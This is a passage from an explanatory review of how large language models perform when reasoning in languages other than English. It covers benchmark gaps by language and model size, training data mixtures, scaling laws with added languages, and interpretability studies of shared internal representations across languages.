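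They first tested four sizes of the DeepSeek series on 60 AIME problems, with five attempts at each. When reasoning in English, the larger models answered questions in high-resource and mid-resource languages nearly as accurately as questions in English. Accuracy on questions in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili remained much lower, even at 32 billion parameters.

Accuracy improved much less with model size when models reasoned in the language of the question. At 32 billion parameters, it was 28.8 points lower on average than with English reasoning. In every language, including Chinese and French, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English. In the three low-resource languages, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

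Two models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B show the same pattern. They are Nvidia's Nemotron, with 49 billion parameters, and the Llama version of the DeepSeek series, with 70 billion.

| Language of the question | Nemotron, English reasoning | Nemotron, own-language reasoning | DeepSeek-Llama, English reasoning | DeepSeek-Llama, own-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.7% | 69.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
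| French | 69.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Thai | 66.0% | 20.3% | 51.0% | 21.3% |
| Telugu | 56.7% | 9.3% | 45.3% | 17.3% |
| Swahili | 65.7% | 12.0% | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Average of the nine | 65.5% | 24.7% | 52.6% | 24.2% |

Changing the language of the question lowered Nemotron's score by 4.2 points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning as well lowered it by another 40.8. Understanding the question is therefore a minor problem for this model. This doesn't contradict the results of Kang and colleagues, whose models reasoned in English and so avoided the larger loss.

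The scoring makes the second loss look somewhat larger. The team marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of the text was in the required language. DeepSeek-Llama met this requirement in only 25% of its Japanese attempts, and it scored 6.0% in Japanese. The models also had to stop after 32,768 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 31,100 tokens when it reasoned in Telugu and 7,700 when it reasoned in French, so its Telugu replies must often have reached the limit before finishing.

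The loss was much smaller on shorter problems. On MMLU-ProX, where replies with English reasoning averaged 2,900 tokens instead of 11,300, reasoning in the question's language was competitive with English reasoning in the high-resource and mid-resource languages, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better with it in Chinese and French. Barua and colleagues conclude that long reasoning in languages other than English is fragile and that understanding the question is the main limit on short problems. This fits the formula, in which a slight drop in the reliability of each step has little effect over 10 steps but a large one over 100.

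One of the two abilities can also improve while the other gets worse. The team trained three base models on the same 20,000 English examples of reasoning. One of the models had received extra pretraining on mathematics in English and Chinese. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it averaged 81.4% when it reasoned in English, compared with 80.4% for the version without the extra pretraining. When it reasoned in the question's language, it averaged only 12.6%, compared with 32.3%. Part of this drop came from replies that switched to English, which counted as wrong.

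### Training models to reason in other languages

Making a model that learned to reason in English reason in another language tests a skill it has hardly been trained in. Barua and colleagues found that a small amount of training in the other language helps a lot. They trained one model on 1,000 English examples and others on the same examples translated into each language. When the models reasoned in the question's language, those trained on the translations scored an average of 44.1 points higher on the 500 mathematics problems and 14.6 points higher on AIME than the one trained on English.

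Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, repeated the comparison with far more training. They translated about 500,000 English reasoning examples into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. For each language, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B's base model on about 10 billion tokens. Both copies were trained on questions and answers in that language, but one learned to reason in that language and the other in English.

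They averaged accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They also gave the first copy the tests in English, and it still reasoned in the language it was trained in.

| Language | Question and reasoning in the language | English question, reasoning in the language | Question in the language, English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
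| German | 72.6% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| Spanish | 72.4% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Chinese | 70.8% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Reasoning in the target language instead of English now lowered accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.5 points. Most of the loss that Barua and colleagues measured therefore comes from a lack of training, and models of this size can reason well in other languages, including Swahili. The result still depends on the problems, though. On AIME, the Swahili copy that reasoned in English led by 12 points (59.7% to 47.7%), but on the repaired MGSM problems, the copy that reasoned in Swahili led by 3.5 points.

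Every copy scored higher on English questions, although none had seen English during this training. The gain was 1.3 to 1.4 points for the European languages, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. The Swahili copy reasoned in Swahili in both cases, so the difference comes from the question. A copy trained entirely in English scored 77.0% on the English tests, about 10 points above the Swahili copy on Swahili questions. The language of the question accounts for 5.5 points of that gap, and everything else, including the reasoning, accounts for 4.6. Some of the 5.5 points may come from faulty translations, since a mistranslated question lowers the score just as a misread one does.

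The copy trained entirely in English scored only 38.0% on the Swahili tests, although it reasoned in English. The copy trained on Swahili questions, which also reasoned in English, scored 70.5%. Reasoning in English therefore does not prevent misreading, and training on questions in a language can recover much of the lost accuracy.

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and Qwen3-8B has 36. To improve reasoning without more training, the team also tried replacing a block of ten middle layers in the Swahili copy with the same layers from the English copy. Accuracy on the Swahili tests rose from 67.0% to 69.1%, closing 60% of the gap to the copy that reasoned in English, and the model still reasoned in Swahili. Similar swaps closed 83% of the gap in German, 89% in French, all of it in Spanish and 27% in Chinese, where the team swapped eight layers. In a test on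 French, middle layers from the German or Chinese copy didn't help. These results suggest that part of the remaining loss lies in the middle layers, where the languages largely share internal representations, and that training in English strengthens those layers most.

All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter base model and machine-translated training data, apart from a small check in French on another model.

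### Mistakes made along the way

In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) estimated how often wrong answers in low-resource languages begin with a misread question when a model reasons in English. They used GPT-4o mini to judge which wrong answers from Qwen's QwQ-32B came from a translation mistake that reasoning in the original language would have avoided.

Failure to understand the question caused 77% of wrong answers on MGSM in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On the much harder GPQA questions, the share ranged only from 44% down to 33%, so most wrong answers had some other cause even in low-resource languages. Some of the mistakes on MGSM may also come from faulty translations in the original version of the test, which the team used.

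Barua and colleagues sampled 100 of the DeepSeek-Llama model's wrong answers on AIME for each language and setting, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify each one by its most serious mistake. When the model reasoned in the question's language, a smaller share of its wrong answers came from a faulty reasoning step, but 76% of all its answers were wrong, instead of 47%. The last two columns of the table convert the shares into mistakes per 100 answers, assuming the sample is typical of all wrong answers.

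| Type of mistake | Share of wrong answers, English reasoning | Share, own-language reasoning | Per 100 answers, English reasoning | Per 100 answers, own-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty step of reasoning | 47.6% | 34.4% | 23 | 26 |
| Missing or misused concept | 21.4% | 24.9% | 10 | 19 |
| Misread question or wrong calculation | 30.3% | 29.4% | 14 | 22 |
| Unusable output, such as endless repetition | 0.7% | 11.3% | 0 | 9 |

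Every type of mistake became more common, with the largest increases in misused concepts and unusable output, so the model had more trouble recalling concepts and writing in the language than making logical deductions. The conversion is rough because the sample included only answers in the required language, while the totals also count replies in the wrong language as mistakes.

Stage-by-stage results from Enevoldsen and colleagues on school arithmetic and from Jain and colleagues on long puzzles also suggest that models make errors after the reading stage.

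A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning supported their answers. They collected about 65,000 replies from six models to questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They translated the replies into English, removed the final answers and asked Llama 4 Scout which answer the remaining text supported. They counted a reply as inconsistent if Llama's choice differed from the model's own answer.

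Inconsistency was more common in the two languages the team classed as lower-resourced, Ukrainian and Korean, but only because of Korean. The average rate across the six models was 2.4% in English, 3.1% in Spanish, 3.6% in Ukrainian, 4.9% in Arabic, 6.2% in Hindi and 10.9% in Korean. Korean has more crawled web pages than Arabic, which the team classed as higher-resourced. The rates matched script better than resource class, with lower rates in the two languages that use the Latin alphabet.

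These rates are small compared with the possible measurement errors. Llama 4 Scout agreed with human judges on the supported answer in only 15 of 24 cases. A Spanish speaker found mistakes in 2 of 30 translated replies, or 6.7%, which is more than twice the rate of inconsistency in Spanish. Some of the inconsistency in Korean may therefore come from translating the replies. The result gives reason to doubt that equal accuracy means equally good reasoning, but it can't show whether the models misread the questions or reasoned badly.

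## Why might a larger model do more with little text in a language?

Within a model family, larger models usually understand Swahili questions better than smaller ones, even though the web has no more Swahili text for them to learn from. Experiments suggest that size could help because larger models forget less of what they rarely see in training, have more room for many languages at once, and transfer more of what they learn in one language to others. But some of the improvement may come from training data instead, because developers may also train their strongest models on more non-English text. They rarely publish how much text they use in each language.

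### Remembering what appears seldom

During training, a model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Patterns from a common language change the parameters in every batch, but those from a rare language do so only occasionally, and the batches in between can undo the change.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting invented tasks into ordinary training text. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. One task was to compare two tokens according to a secret ordering of 100 tokens. The other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The team trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested on the other half, so a model couldn't pass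 by memorising answers. The frequency of examples ranged from a thousand per batch of about 4 million tokens to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed. On modular addition, only the larger models learned the rule well enough to solve new pairs, and only when examples were frequent.

Another experiment kept the total number of examples the same but changed their spacing. Some models saw one comparison example in every batch, and others saw 100 in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to worse results, which suggests that forgetting, and not just a lack of examples, hurts performance. Larger models forgot less between groups of examples.

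The team also measured how far ordinary text pushed the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task in the same direction as the task did, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero.

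The paper also gives a simplified mathematical version, in which a model has room for N features and ends up with the N that have the highest utility,

u = π × λ,

where π is how often a task appears and λ is how much of the task's error the feature removes. Suppose that 99% of the text is English and 1% is Swahili, and that the j-th most useful feature in each language removes error in proportion to 1/j². The ninth English feature has a utility of 0.99/81 = 0.012, while the first Swahili feature has only 0.010. A model with room for nine features therefore learns no Swahili at all.

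| Room for features | English features learned | Swahili features learned | English error left | Swahili error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 6% | 100% |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 0.6% | 6% |

The gap falls from 94 points to about 5, but the larger model's error rate is still about ten times as high in Swahili as in English. Similarly, Qwen 2.5's gap in points on school arithmetic shrank with model size, while its log-odds gap hardly changed.

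The example assumes that English and Swahili share no features, which is too pessimistic if arithmetic learned in one helps in the other. The injected tasks are also much simpler than a language, with examples only three tokens long. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues note that they did not test larger models or models trained for unusually long. They suggest that showing a model more examples of a rare task might take fewer resources than making the model larger.

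*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern for facts that occur naturally in text. Among models trained on the same text, most did about equally well on facts the text mentions often but differed on rare ones. The models varied in design as well as size.

The total amount of training text also matters. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million words better learned the words that occurred equally often in both collections. Comparisons between commercial models usually don't separate this effect from that of model size.

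### Sharing room among languages

All the languages in a model share its parameters. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first and then hurts, an effect it called the curse of multilinguality. Accuracy on XNLI's sentence pairs rose as the number of languages in the model went from 7 to 15, especially in low-resource languages, and then fell. It was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

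Widening the 30-language model restored its performance to the level of the 7-language model. An even wider 100-language model still performed worse. The team attributed this gap to the vocabulary, because every model had 150,000 tokens to divide among its languages.

The final model, XLM-R, came in two sizes covering the same 100 languages. The larger version scored 3.3 points higher in English (89.1% against 85.8%) and 7.4 points higher in Swahili (73.9% against 66.5%). The gap between the two languages shrank from 19.3 points to 15.2, but in log-odds it shrank only from 1.11 to 1.06.

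Adding languages can also hurt because each one gets a smaller share of the training. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the text and computation per language constant. The models read pictures of text, so the languages don't share a token vocabulary either. Adding languages still lowered scores in the four original languages on all five tests, but a larger model more than made up for the loss.

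Extra data may not help as much as a larger model. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models on rewriting non-standard spellings in standard form. Performance peaked with a few training languages and fell as more were added, whether the total amount of training text was fixed or grew with each language. The experiment couldn't show whether the drop came from a shortage of parameters or from interference between languages.

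But crowding seems to hurt high-resource languages most. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models to measure how learning ten other languages affects a model's performance in one language. For a language with 1 million tokens of its own, adding a billion tokens from similar languages had the same effect as having 22% more text in that language, while for a language with a billion tokens, it had the same effect as having 63% less.

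Crowding by itself therefore doesn't explain why models do worse in Swahili than in English. It could matter more in commercial training, where Swahili makes up a tiny share of the text compared with English. The models in this study also had at most 45 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest models in the arithmetic study by Enevoldsen and colleagues.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and sentences, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 12 languages to 200 would require ln 200 / ln 12 = 2.1 times the space, rather than the 17 times needed if space grew in proportion to the number of languages. The proof shows that a good arrangement of embeddings exists, but training may not find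 it, and the paper's own experiments did show a curse of multilinguality.

### What an added language costs

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one that includes the number of languages. Their 774 training runs used models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The formula is

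L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in each language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, and A, B, α and β are constants. The team estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. A positive φ means that a model needs more parameters as languages are added. A negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help.

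To multiply the number of languages by r while keeping the loss in each the same, a developer uses the least compute by multiplying the parameters by r^(φ/α) and the text per language by r^(ψ/β). Four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or about 0.69 times the text per language. These figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β is about −0.27.

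Now take a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens in each of ten languages, and add an eleventh, so that r = 1.1. The model then needs

2 × 1.1^0.24 ≈ 2.05 billion parameters and 10 × 1.1^(−0.27) ≈ 9.7 billion tokens per language.

Parameters rise by about 2% and total text by about 7%, from 100 billion tokens to 107 billion. Longpre and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size does more to offset added languages than increasing its training text.

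The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training. In the collection used, English has 2.8 trillion tokens and Swahili has 770 million, so a model would have to read all the Swahili text almost 13 times to reach 9.7 billion tokens. A model learns less each time it repeats the same text, and this version of the formula doesn't account for that. It also applies the same penalty for added languages to English and Swahili, so it can't show whether size helps low-resource languages in particular.

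In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of a layer's blocks of parameters, called experts, so adding experts adds parameters without much extra computation. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, trained models with 1 to 32 experts, using one expert per token. They measured how much the loss in 12 languages rose when they trained the model on 200 languages instead of only those 12, with the same number of training tokens in each of the 12. The last column of the table converts this rise into the average fall in the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

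| Experts | Rise in loss | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 0.065 | 6.3% |
| 16 | 0.032 | 3.2% |
| 32 | 0.014 | 1.3% |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than with one. The result held when the team repeated part of the experiment with different random starting points, although the reduction was 66% in one of the three runs.

Averages can hide declines in individual languages. When a model was expanded from 50 languages to 200, it needed 1.92 times as much computation to bring its average loss in the original 50 back to the earlier level, and 32 of the 50 still had higher loss than before. Bringing all 50 back to their earlier levels took 2.32 times as much.

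A lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. On HellaSwag and a similar test, extra experts improved accuracy, but less in the models with 200 languages than in those with 12. Dag and colleagues therefore show that more parameters let a model handle more languages, but not that they narrow a gap in reasoning.

### What carries over from other languages

A model may need little Swahili text if it can reuse what it learned in English. Arithmetic is the same in both languages, so the model might only have to learn which Swahili words go with operations it already knows. Nicholas and Bhatia describe this as high-resource languages bootstrapping low-resource ones. They also warn that a model can carry over the wrong associations, such as linking doves with peace in Basque, where the word for dove, "uso", can be an insult.

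Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps another by training 2-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of both. They compared each with a model trained only on the target language for d tokens, where d was 42 billion. If the two-language model needs b tokens in total to reach the same loss, the transfer score is

(2d − b) / d.

A score of zero means the second language made no difference, since half of the tokens are in the target language. A positive score means the second language helped. The team measured some pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs.

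On average, the second language slowed learning. The mean score was −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was one of the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 target languages compared. Larger models scored better, mainly because languages that interfered with each other in small models did so less in large ones.

These scores probably understate how much transfer helps when text is scarce, because 42 billion tokens is more than 50 times the Swahili text in the collection. But the study of small models by Chang and colleagues suggests that the benefit is modest even then. At best, adding text from other languages helped as much as adding a third more text in the low-resource language.

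Both studies measure how well models predict text, and mathematical reasoning may transfer more easily. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained Tiny Aya, Cohere's 3.35-billion-parameter model, to reason in the language of the question. They started with reasoning examples in 44 languages other than English and ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages, then added more and more English reasoning examples. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose across the 45 languages tested, and the model kept reasoning in the language of the question. The added English examples made almost no difference to open-ended writing.

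Transfer works less well for low-resource languages. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, post-trained five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and on API calling, which means writing correct commands for other software. They compared models trained on several other languages with models trained on just English and the test language. In high-resource languages, the largest model in each family always did at least as well when trained on nine other languages as when trained on English and the test language. In low-resource languages, it did as well in only 62.5% of cases and never did better. Training on the test language mattered most for the smallest model, which fits the idea that transfer improves with model size.

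### How much the training mixture can change

PaLM's three sizes were trained on the same text, so comparing them is a fair test of size. For most recent models, however, outsiders can't check the training data mixture. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that the Qwen team has not released Qwen3's post-training data, so outsiders can't tell how many reasoning examples were in languages other than English. Nvidia did publish a post-training collection for its Nemotron models. The company translated the questions and answers into five languages but left the chains of thought in English.

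Experiments with models of fixed size show that the mixture of training languages can have a large effect. Dhaliwal and colleagues carried out 220 training runs with different combinations of up to ten languages. Each language contributed translations of the same 10,000 mathematics problems, so adding a language added training text but no new problems. Adding one other language to English-only training raised accuracy on MGSM in that language by a median of 8.4 points. It also raised accuracy in English by 3.4 points and in languages in neither training set by 1.6.

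Adding more languages mostly helped the low-resource ones and did little for the others. The one clear exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on API calling, where accuracy slipped once the mixture had more than four or five languages. The languages seem to have crowded each other out in this small model, which didn't happen in the larger ones.

In a regression over all the runs, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with 30 points more accuracy, and including the test language in post-training was associated with 9 points more. By this estimate, including the language helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. The mixtures with more languages also contained more examples in total, so some of the gain from including the language may come from longer training.

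Mofakhami and colleagues found a larger effect from data that contained no reasoning. They trained Tiny Aya on reasoning examples in English and ten other languages, then replaced some of the English examples with ordinary questions and answers in many languages. When the replacements made up 10% of the training data, accuracy on MGSM rose from 49% to 67% in languages for which the model had seen no reasoning examples. The share of chains of thought written in the question's language rose from 46% to 89%. Too much of this data was harmful, and at about 40% the model began to skip its reasoning.

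The rise from 49% to 67% is 0.75 in log-odds. On similar problems in Enevoldsen and colleagues' study, doubling a model's size added about 0.95, so changing a tenth of the training data had roughly the same effect as making the model 1.7 times as large. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and languages.

Models from different developers can differ just as much. Mofakhami and colleagues also trained a version of Tiny Aya that reasons in English and compared it with Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B on an extended MGSM and PolyMath. The PolyMath score leaves out the easiest level.

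| Model | MGSM, English | MGSM, other languages | PolyMath, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, reasoning in English | 92.8% | 70.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.4% | 52.2% | 39.8% |

Tiny Aya is smaller than Qwen, but its gap between English and the other languages on school arithmetic is 22 points, compared with Qwen's 44. The comparison favours Tiny Aya somewhat because it excludes languages that Tiny Aya doesn't support. On the harder PolyMath problems, Qwen is 21 points ahead in the languages other than English. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to reinforcement learning, which they did not use to train Tiny Aya and which helps most with competition mathematics.

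## Do larger models use the same internal steps for every language?

Language models use some of the same internal components for different languages, mostly in their middle layers. It is unclear whether this overlap increases with model size. Anthropic found more than twice as much overlap in one of its models as in a smaller one, but in two other model families, the larger models separated languages more than the smaller ones did.

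According to the hypothesis of a shared internal representation, a model's early layers convert a question into a representation of its meaning that doesn't depend on the language, its middle layers work out an answer, and its last layers put the answer into words. This would be one way for abilities learned in English to carry over to Swahili.

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token, so any sharing between languages has to emerge as a by-product. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) builds on the theory that a model without enough neurons to represent "dog" separately in every language has to reuse the same ones. As pretraining went on, the models' representations of different languages became more closely aligned, and some neurons came to respond to the same concept in several languages. Translated sentence pairs in the training text seem to make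 little difference. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), models trained on Finnish and English developed middle-layer representations shared by both languages, with or without such pairs.

If models share internal steps across languages because their capacity is limited, a larger model might share fewer, since it has room to treat each language separately. But it might share more if the extra capacity lets it form more abstract concepts.

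### Decoding the middle layers

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer changes. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state h with a list of numbers U for each token t in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(U_t · h) / Σ exp(U_s · h),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so researchers can apply this formula to a middle layer and see which word the model would write if it stopped there. They call this technique the logit lens.

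*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) applied the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate layers into word predictions, to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained mostly on English text. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", and the model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". Intermediate layers ranked the English word "flower" first, while the last layer ranked the Chinese word first.

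The table shows the pattern for translation into Chinese in the largest model. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. A random choice among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits. Token energy measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the model's output vocabulary.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
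| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

All three sizes of Llama 2 followed this pattern, so the experiment provides no evidence that larger models depend less on English. Results were similar for German, French and Russian.

These results don't show that Llama 2 translates everything into English. Token energy is low in the middle layers, which means much of the hidden state there holds information that doesn't directly affect the choice of the next word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of its training text.

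The logit lens also shows only the part of the hidden state that points towards words. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with other methods on up to 12 models in up to 27 languages. One of these methods learns which hidden states texts in each language typically produce, then estimates which language a new hidden state most resembles, without converting it into words. On the same exam questions, this method found much less English than the logit lens did, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability.

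Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right because there is no independent way to check which language a hidden state is "in". Each method may be biased towards a particular answer, since the logit lens depends on how the model maps hidden states to output words, while the alternative learns from hidden states labelled with the language of the input.

The amount of English also depends on the model. On translation tasks, logit lens outputs contained less English for Aya-23, a multilingual model, than for Llama 2, and the least for Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, Qwen3 shifted towards English tokens at earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did.

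### Tracing features from one language to another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for components shared across languages in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without relying on output words. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, many of which correspond to a concept people can name, such as smallness. They then traced which features influenced one another and the answer.

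The team asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 multilingual features they identified as taking part in answering, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential features in every language. The three computations therefore overlapped but were not identical.

The team then changed features in the original model to check that it used them:

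- They replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question.
- They replaced the features for smallness with those for heat, also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language of the text. The model gave the same answer in a different language.

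This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because features taken from English text changed the French and Chinese answers as predicted. However, the first replacement worked only when the team made the "synonym" features several times as active as normal. The method also gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

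To measure sharing more broadly, the team recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their translations. If A and B are the sets of features active in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number active in both divided by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 100 features and 50 of these are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the larger model shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages. The increase was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet.

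This is the most direct evidence that larger models share more across languages, but it comes from two models and three languages, all with a lot of digital text, so it can't show whether a larger model represents Swahili in the shared space. The two models may also differ in their training text.

The overlap between English and French features also rises with the length of the passage, according to preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). This rise doesn't seem to come from features that become active regardless of meaning. When the team compared single sentences, the last sentences of translated paragraphs overlapped more than the first, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less. Anthropic concludes that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. Overlap on short questions may therefore understate how much a model can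 share across languages.

### Larger models that keep languages apart

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found the opposite effect of size in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the question's language and in English.

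In the middle layers of the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, the English options were more probable than those in the question's own language. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the options in the question's own language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. When the hidden states for 50 matched reading questions were plotted, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but Yoruba and other low-resource languages stayed apart. In the largest Gemma, the languages overlapped only partly and then separated into clusters.

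Within a model, accuracy tended to be lower in languages where the middle layers leaned away from English. This disadvantage seemed smaller in larger models. Using reading comprehension questions in 122 languages, Lim and colleagues correlated how far Qwen 2.5 leaned towards the question's language with how consistently it ranked the answer options across languages. The correlation was −0.4 for the smallest model, −0.2 for the middle one and 0 for the largest. They suggest that large models have enough parameters to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language.

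This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, because the two teams measured different things. Anthropic counted features that were active anywhere in a passage, while Lim and colleagues looked at the words in which a model was forming its answer. A model could use shared features to understand a question and still prepare the answer in the question's language. The teams also studied models from different developers.

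Training can also increase sharing without making a model larger. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) used six languages to measure the proportion of neurons shared across languages. The proportion rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, three generations with about 7 billion parameters each. This makes it harder to attribute the difference between Anthropic's two models to size.

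### Parameters for mathematics in four languages

Most of these experiments use single words or general text. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) looks for parameters that matter for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion.

Each parameter's score was its absolute value multiplied by the strength of the signals it received while the model processed a set of problems. Each language's mathematics-specific parameters were those that scored highest on school arithmetic, excluding any that also scored highly on general questions.

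English had the most of these parameters and Hindi the fewest, with German and French in between. Accuracy followed the same order. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, solved 76.5% of the arithmetic problems in English, 58.5% in German, 58.0% in French and 41.5% in Hindi.

The team took the same proportion of top parameters for arithmetic as for general questions, so a language has few mathematics-specific parameters when its two lists are similar. The counts therefore show how much the two lists differ, and the method doesn't support reading them as amounts of mathematical ability. Hindi's low count means that the model relies on many of the same parameters for arithmetic and for other questions in Hindi. Many of these shared parameters may be involved in reading Hindi.

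The sets for different languages overlapped well above chance in the middle layers but little in the first and last few layers, especially in the larger models. Shomali and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models have room for separate parameters for each language. The lower overlap in larger models agrees better with Lim and colleagues than with Anthropic's comparison, although low overlap in the first and last layers is compatible with more sharing in the middle.

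Hindi overlapped less with English than with German or French. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the models may handle languages other than English in a common way that differs from how they handle English. But the size of the English set could also explain this result. Suppose the English set has 200 parameters, the German set 120 and the Hindi set 100, and the Hindi set shares 50 with each of the other two. Hindi's overlap is then 50/250, or 20%, with English and 50/170, or 29%, with German.

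To check whether the parameters matter, the team set them to zero. Arithmetic scores fell substantially, while general scores changed little. Multiplying the parameters by 1.1 in the smallest model often raised its arithmetic scores, mainly by correcting calculation errors rather than improving the solution steps. The team evaluated each language's results separately, so these tests show that a language's parameters matter for arithmetic in that language, but not whether Hindi arithmetic depends on the English parameters.

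### Answers that form before the model writes them down

A model can sometimes work out an answer before its chain of thought reaches it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this hidden reasoning in 11 languages, using DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason in the language of the question, then cut off its chain of thought at different points and asked for the answer immediately.

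Suppose that the model sees a fraction r of its chain of thought. Let a(r) be the share of problems it then solves, and g(r) the share of those solved problems in which the answer already appears in the visible text. The score for hidden reasoning is

∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr.

If a model solved 60% of problems at every cut-off, and the answer was already visible in a quarter of them, it would score 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The table gives scores on MGSM's school arithmetic problems.

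| Parameters (billions) | English | Chinese | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
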